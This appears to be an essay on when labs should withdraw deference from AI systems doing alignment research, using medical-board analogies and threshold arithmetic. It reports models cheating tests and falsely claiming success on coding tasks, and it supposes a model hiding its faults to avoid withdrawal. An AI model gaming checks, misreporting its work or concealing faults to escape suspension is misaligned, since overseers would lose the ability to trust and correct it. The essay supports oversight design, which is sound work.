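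*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, looks at what could go wrong even if no AI system is working against its developers. The plan it examines draws on proposals by Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. Under this plan, each generation of AI agents works with people to produce evidence that the next generation is safe, and people delegate more of the research as the agents improve.

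The plan could fail through honest error. Developers train these agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones people are least likely to catch. The agents can also make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and thereby revealing to the model being tested that it is in a test. Current models already misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples.

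Human researchers make mistakes too, so whether an AI system deserves deference should depend on how it compares with the people it would replace, given the same task, time and information, and not on whether it is perfect. This comparison is hardest to make for conceptual work, where experts disagree about which human research is good.

### Where the comparison with doctors fails

Withdrawing deference from a model is in some ways easier than withdrawing it from a doctor. A model has no livelihood to protect and no right to a hearing, and a developer can stop it at once, as the pauses of 2026 showed. Identical copies of a model also share any faults from training, so one decision can protect everyone who relied on any copy.

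The same shared faults make detection harder. A hospital with 100 surgeons, each with a 1 percent chance of being unfit, will probably have one unfit surgeon or none, and it can compare a suspect with the rest. If a laboratory runs 100 copies of a model that has a 1 percent chance of being unfit, there is a 99 percent chance that none are unfit and a 1 percent chance that all are. The average is the same, but in the bad case the laboratory has no sound copies for comparison. The charts that could have exposed Shipman depended on other GPs having normal death rates.

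A second opinion from another copy is worth little for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of scheming starts at 10 percent and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.01 percent. If all ten depend on one assumption and are together worth no more than a single paper, the chance is still about 5 percent, nearly 500 times as high.

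A state that licensed a diagnostic AI system the way it licenses clinicians would also face this problem. One examination could cover every copy of the system, but an undetected fault could affect all of them. Revoking the licence would remove the system from every clinic on the same day, including clinics with no other way to diagnose patients.

Revocation also works partly as a threat. Even if the board never acts, a doctor who fears losing income and reputation has a reason to take care. A laboratory can't assume that a model minds being withdrawn. If a model did act to avoid withdrawal, it might succeed as well by hiding evidence of its faults as by doing better work. The threat may work better on the developer, which has a reason to look for serious faults before it relies on a system, though not afterwards, when finding them would disrupt its own work.

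The largest difference may be who can take over. When a board suspends a surgeon, other surgeons can treat the patients and judge the surgeon's work. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in a later stage of automation, AI agents will invent new concepts and measures while people act more like a funding body that evaluates the results of a grant. These people might still have the authority to withdraw deference, but they could struggle to tell when to use it or to do the research themselves.

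### How much suspicion is enough?

The rule for suspending an AI system comes from weighing the same two kinds of error as a medical board's standard of proof. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is unfit for its task. Let $C$ be the cost of suspending a sound system until a review ends, and $H$ the harm of keeping an unfit one in use for the same period. By the same reasoning as before, the laboratory should suspend when

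$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

Now suppose that 2 percent of systems like this one are unfit, and that the laboratory has a test that sets off an alarm for 60 percent of unfit systems and 5 percent of sound ones. After an alarm, the probability that the system is unfit is

$$p = \frac{0.02 \times 0.60}{0.02 \times 0.60 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.20.$$

Whether 20 percent is enough depends on how much the laboratory needs the system. In the table, $H$ stays at 100 while $C$ grows. All the numbers are illustrative.

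| Dependence on the system | $C$ | Threshold | Suspend after the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work and can take over at once | 1 | 1% | Yes |
| People can take over after some delay | 10 | 9% | Yes |
| Few people can do the work, and rivals carry on | 50 | 33% | No |
| Nobody can take over | 200 | 67% | No |

The alarm is equally strong evidence in every row. A laboratory that promised, under the conditions in the first row, to suspend after such an alarm would have a reason to break its promise by the third, even if it weighed costs and harms honestly. The Redwood Research essay describes something similar for the initial decision to defer. A developer should defer once deferring seems better than the alternatives, but as time runs out, that may happen while deferring is still extremely risky.

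Growing dependence does not always raise the threshold, because $H$ can grow too. An unfit system that makes twice as many important decisions can do twice as much harm, and if $C$ and $H$ both double, the threshold stays the same. $H$ could grow much faster than $C$ if the system helps build its successor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that in such a process occasional alignment failures could become more common and harder to understand, until people lost control of the systems.

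The laboratory bears most of $C$, in lost time and revenue, but much of $H$ would fall on other people. If $C$ is 10 and $H$ is 100, the right threshold is 9 percent. A laboratory that counted only a tenth of the harm would set the threshold at 50 percent and ignore the alarm.

Delay adds to the harm, as it does with a bad surgeon, because faulty decisions accumulate until someone acts. If a system makes 1,000 judgements a day and 0.2 percent of them are wrong, a laboratory that acts within a day would accumulate two faulty decisions, while one that takes 54 days would accumulate about 108. OpenAI's agents had internet access for 54 days before the company's alert in July.

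### Triggers and suspension before proof

The record of medical boards suggests several requirements for credibly withdrawing deference from AI researchers. These are inferences, because none of the writers on AI discussed here derives them from medicine, and the record can't show how much they would burden a laboratory.

Medical boards have often had warnings but no rule for acting on them. Arizona's board could see which investigations had stalled, but no policy required staff to act. Before a laboratory depends on an AI system, while $C$ is still low, it should decide which findings will automatically end deference. One might be that the system approved a safety argument in which testers had hidden a serious flaw. Another might be that people who rechecked a random sample of its judgements disagreed with more than a set share.

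False alarms would be frequent. If the laboratory ran the test from the example every month, a sound system would have a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm within a year. Staff who had seen several false alarms might ignore a real one, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct warnings about training environments. A more accurate test would help, as would a quick second test that did not share the first one's weaknesses.

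If the triggers are fixed, engineers could also retrain a system until it no longer sets them off, which might remove the fault or only hide it. Some tests should therefore stay out of training, and a named person should be able to suspend deference for reasons the triggers don't cover.

Suspension has to come before proof, because serious harm may occur while the evidence is still being gathered. The Texas board waited to establish a pattern while Duntsch kept operating. Suspending an AI researcher can be much milder than suspending a doctor. The system can go on producing research, as long as nobody acts on its conclusions until a person or a separately trained system has checked them. This is less disruptive than switching the system off, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

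Withdrawing deference works only if there are enough people to do the checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review had already become the constraint at Anthropic. If reviewers can't keep up in normal times, requiring them to check everything amounts to shutting down the work.

Competitive pressure is the hardest objection to answer. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally applies here too, since a laboratory that often suspended its best system on weak evidence could fall behind a less careful rival. The argument is weak against withdrawing deference on one task for a few weeks, but it gets stronger as more tasks depend on the same system. Sharing the same triggers across all leading laboratories would reduce the disadvantage, but only if each could verify that the others were following them.

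### A duty to report and an outside judge

Baylor's findings about Duntsch reached the next hospital only after more patients had been harmed. Others may likewise need to know when a laboratory finds a serious fault in an AI system's judgement, because other developers may train their models in similar ways and customers may rely on the same model for their own research. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

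A duty to report should cover the event, whatever the laboratory calls it. Hospitals avoided reports by ending suspensions on day 30 or describing a restriction as voluntary. A laboratory could do the same by calling a withdrawal a routine upgrade. The duty might apply whenever people stop relying on a system for a safety decision because they doubt its judgement, even if they stop for only a day or replace it with a newer model.

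Reporting takes staff time and could reveal commercial secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. It might also make researchers less candid, since an engineer may not write down a doubt if she knows a regulator could read it. Medicine offers a partial solution, since a hospital must report its decision to restrict a doctor but can keep the committee's discussion private. A laboratory could similarly report the withdrawal of deference and the type of fault, and send the technical details to a smaller group.

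The recipient also needs the competence to judge the report and the power to act on it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026). This would address access but would not by itself give the evaluators power to suspend anything, so they would be closer to a hospital's outside reviewer than to a medical board.

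Outside reviewers can improve a laboratory's reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk through automated research. METR questioned the evidence from a staff survey, because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. But the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. If a thorough review takes months, outside reviewers may always be assessing the previous system.

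A stronger objection is that outsiders could mistakenly halt valuable safety research because they understand it less well than the people doing it. There may also be few qualified judges who have never worked for a laboratory and don't hope to. One compromise would let the outside judge impose a short suspension alone but require a second body's agreement to extend it. This resembles the interim order a medical board can issue before a hearing. Britain also separates the body that investigates doctors from the tribunal that judges them, which suggests that whoever investigates an AI system's fault shouldn't decide whether the system returns.

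### People who can take the work back

Human capacity matters more than any other requirement, because it lowers $C$. If keeping trained people in practice reduces $C$ from 50 to 10 in the earlier example, the threshold falls from 33 percent to 9 percent, and the laboratory can justify acting on the alarm. Without those people, the laboratory may have good triggers and an honest judge and still find that withdrawal is the worse option.

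To keep that capacity, a laboratory could reserve a fraction $f$ of its researchers' time for work without the system. If the system makes a researcher $k$ times as productive, the share of total output it gives up is

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

If researchers reserve a tenth of their time for working without an AI system that triples their productivity, the laboratory loses about 7 percent of its output. The loss never exceeds 10 percent, however good the system becomes. A 7 percent loss could still matter to a laboratory that is only weeks ahead of a rival, and good researchers may not want to spend a tenth of their time on work that the system would do much faster.

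The reserve can also replace a smaller share of the laboratory's output as the system improves. People working alone could replace a third of the output at three times normal productivity, but only about 3 percent at thirty times. By then the main reason to keep them in practice would be so they could judge the work and do the most urgent parts of it. Even this could fail if the research came to depend on arguments that people can't follow, which Bowkis and colleagues consider possible.

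An earlier model is another fallback, and the laboratory already knows its record. But it may share training data and methods with the suspended model, and so have the same fault. A model from a different developer would be less likely to share the fault, but it would need access to confidential research. The laboratory should practise using whichever fallback it chooses. It could withdraw the main system from one task for a week, without warning, and measure how long the work takes to recover. This drill would delay one task by a week and give a much better estimate of $C$ than a guess made during an emergency.

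### Rechecking past work

Withdrawing deference protects only future decisions. As with Paterson's former patients, the laboratory would not know in advance which of the system's past judgements needed attention. In the example with 108 faulty decisions, the system made 54,000 judgements. Checking them all at 20 minutes each would take about 18,000 hours, or nine years of full-time work for one person.

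Checking a random sample would take less time. With an error rate of 0.2 percent, checking 1,500 judgements gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, in about 500 hours. This would help establish whether the system was unfit, but it would leave nearly all the other faulty decisions undiscovered. The laboratory should first recheck the judgements that led it to release a model or remove a safeguard, then those that later research built on. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if an AI researcher designs a flawed measure of safety, the flaw spreads to all the work that tries to improve the score.

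None of this is possible unless the laboratory recorded each judgement, the version of the system that made it and the decisions that relied on it. Keeping such records would slow down everyday work, most of which nobody will need to recheck, and could produce more documents than anyone can read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture what was learned. People could check those more easily, but if the agent shares the original fault, the new studies may omit the evidence of that fault.

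Any recheck that relies on AI has the same difficulty, because copies of the suspended system would tend to approve their own mistakes. A laboratory with too few people to do the recheck by hand would need a system with different training, and would first have to test it on judgements with known errors. Until the recheck was complete, the safest course would be to treat any safety case that relied on the suspended system as unproven. That could mean withdrawing a model that customers already use, which a laboratory would be reluctant to do over errors that may not exist.

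### Evidence for restoration

A suspended system should return only after it passes tests of the kind of judgement it got wrong. A laboratory can put the burden of proof on the people who want the system back, as California's osteopathic board did with Hans Yu's competency exam.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of task that could serve as tests, although they suggest them for research rather than for restoring a suspended system. One uses research projects with known outcomes that finished too recently to be in the system's training data. The other uses questions that are hard for most people but easy for a specialist, who can mark the answers. A laboratory could also test the system with safety arguments that contain hidden flaws, written by people who took no part in repairing it.

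Restoration could then proceed task by task, starting with work that people can check easily. Good results on that work would justify only limited trust in harder judgements. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* (2026) warns that early successes might leave little margin for error if things suddenly fail. A doctor who has taken a course is still the same person, but retraining may change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the repair, so the model's earlier successes are weaker evidence than a doctor's.

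For some judgements there may be no adequate test. Nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous model to find out whether the system was right to call it safe. A strict rule would keep the system away from those decisions indefinitely, and a laboratory under pressure might drop the rule. The laboratory would be more honest if it said beforehand which decisions it could never test the system on, and left those to people for as long as people can make them.
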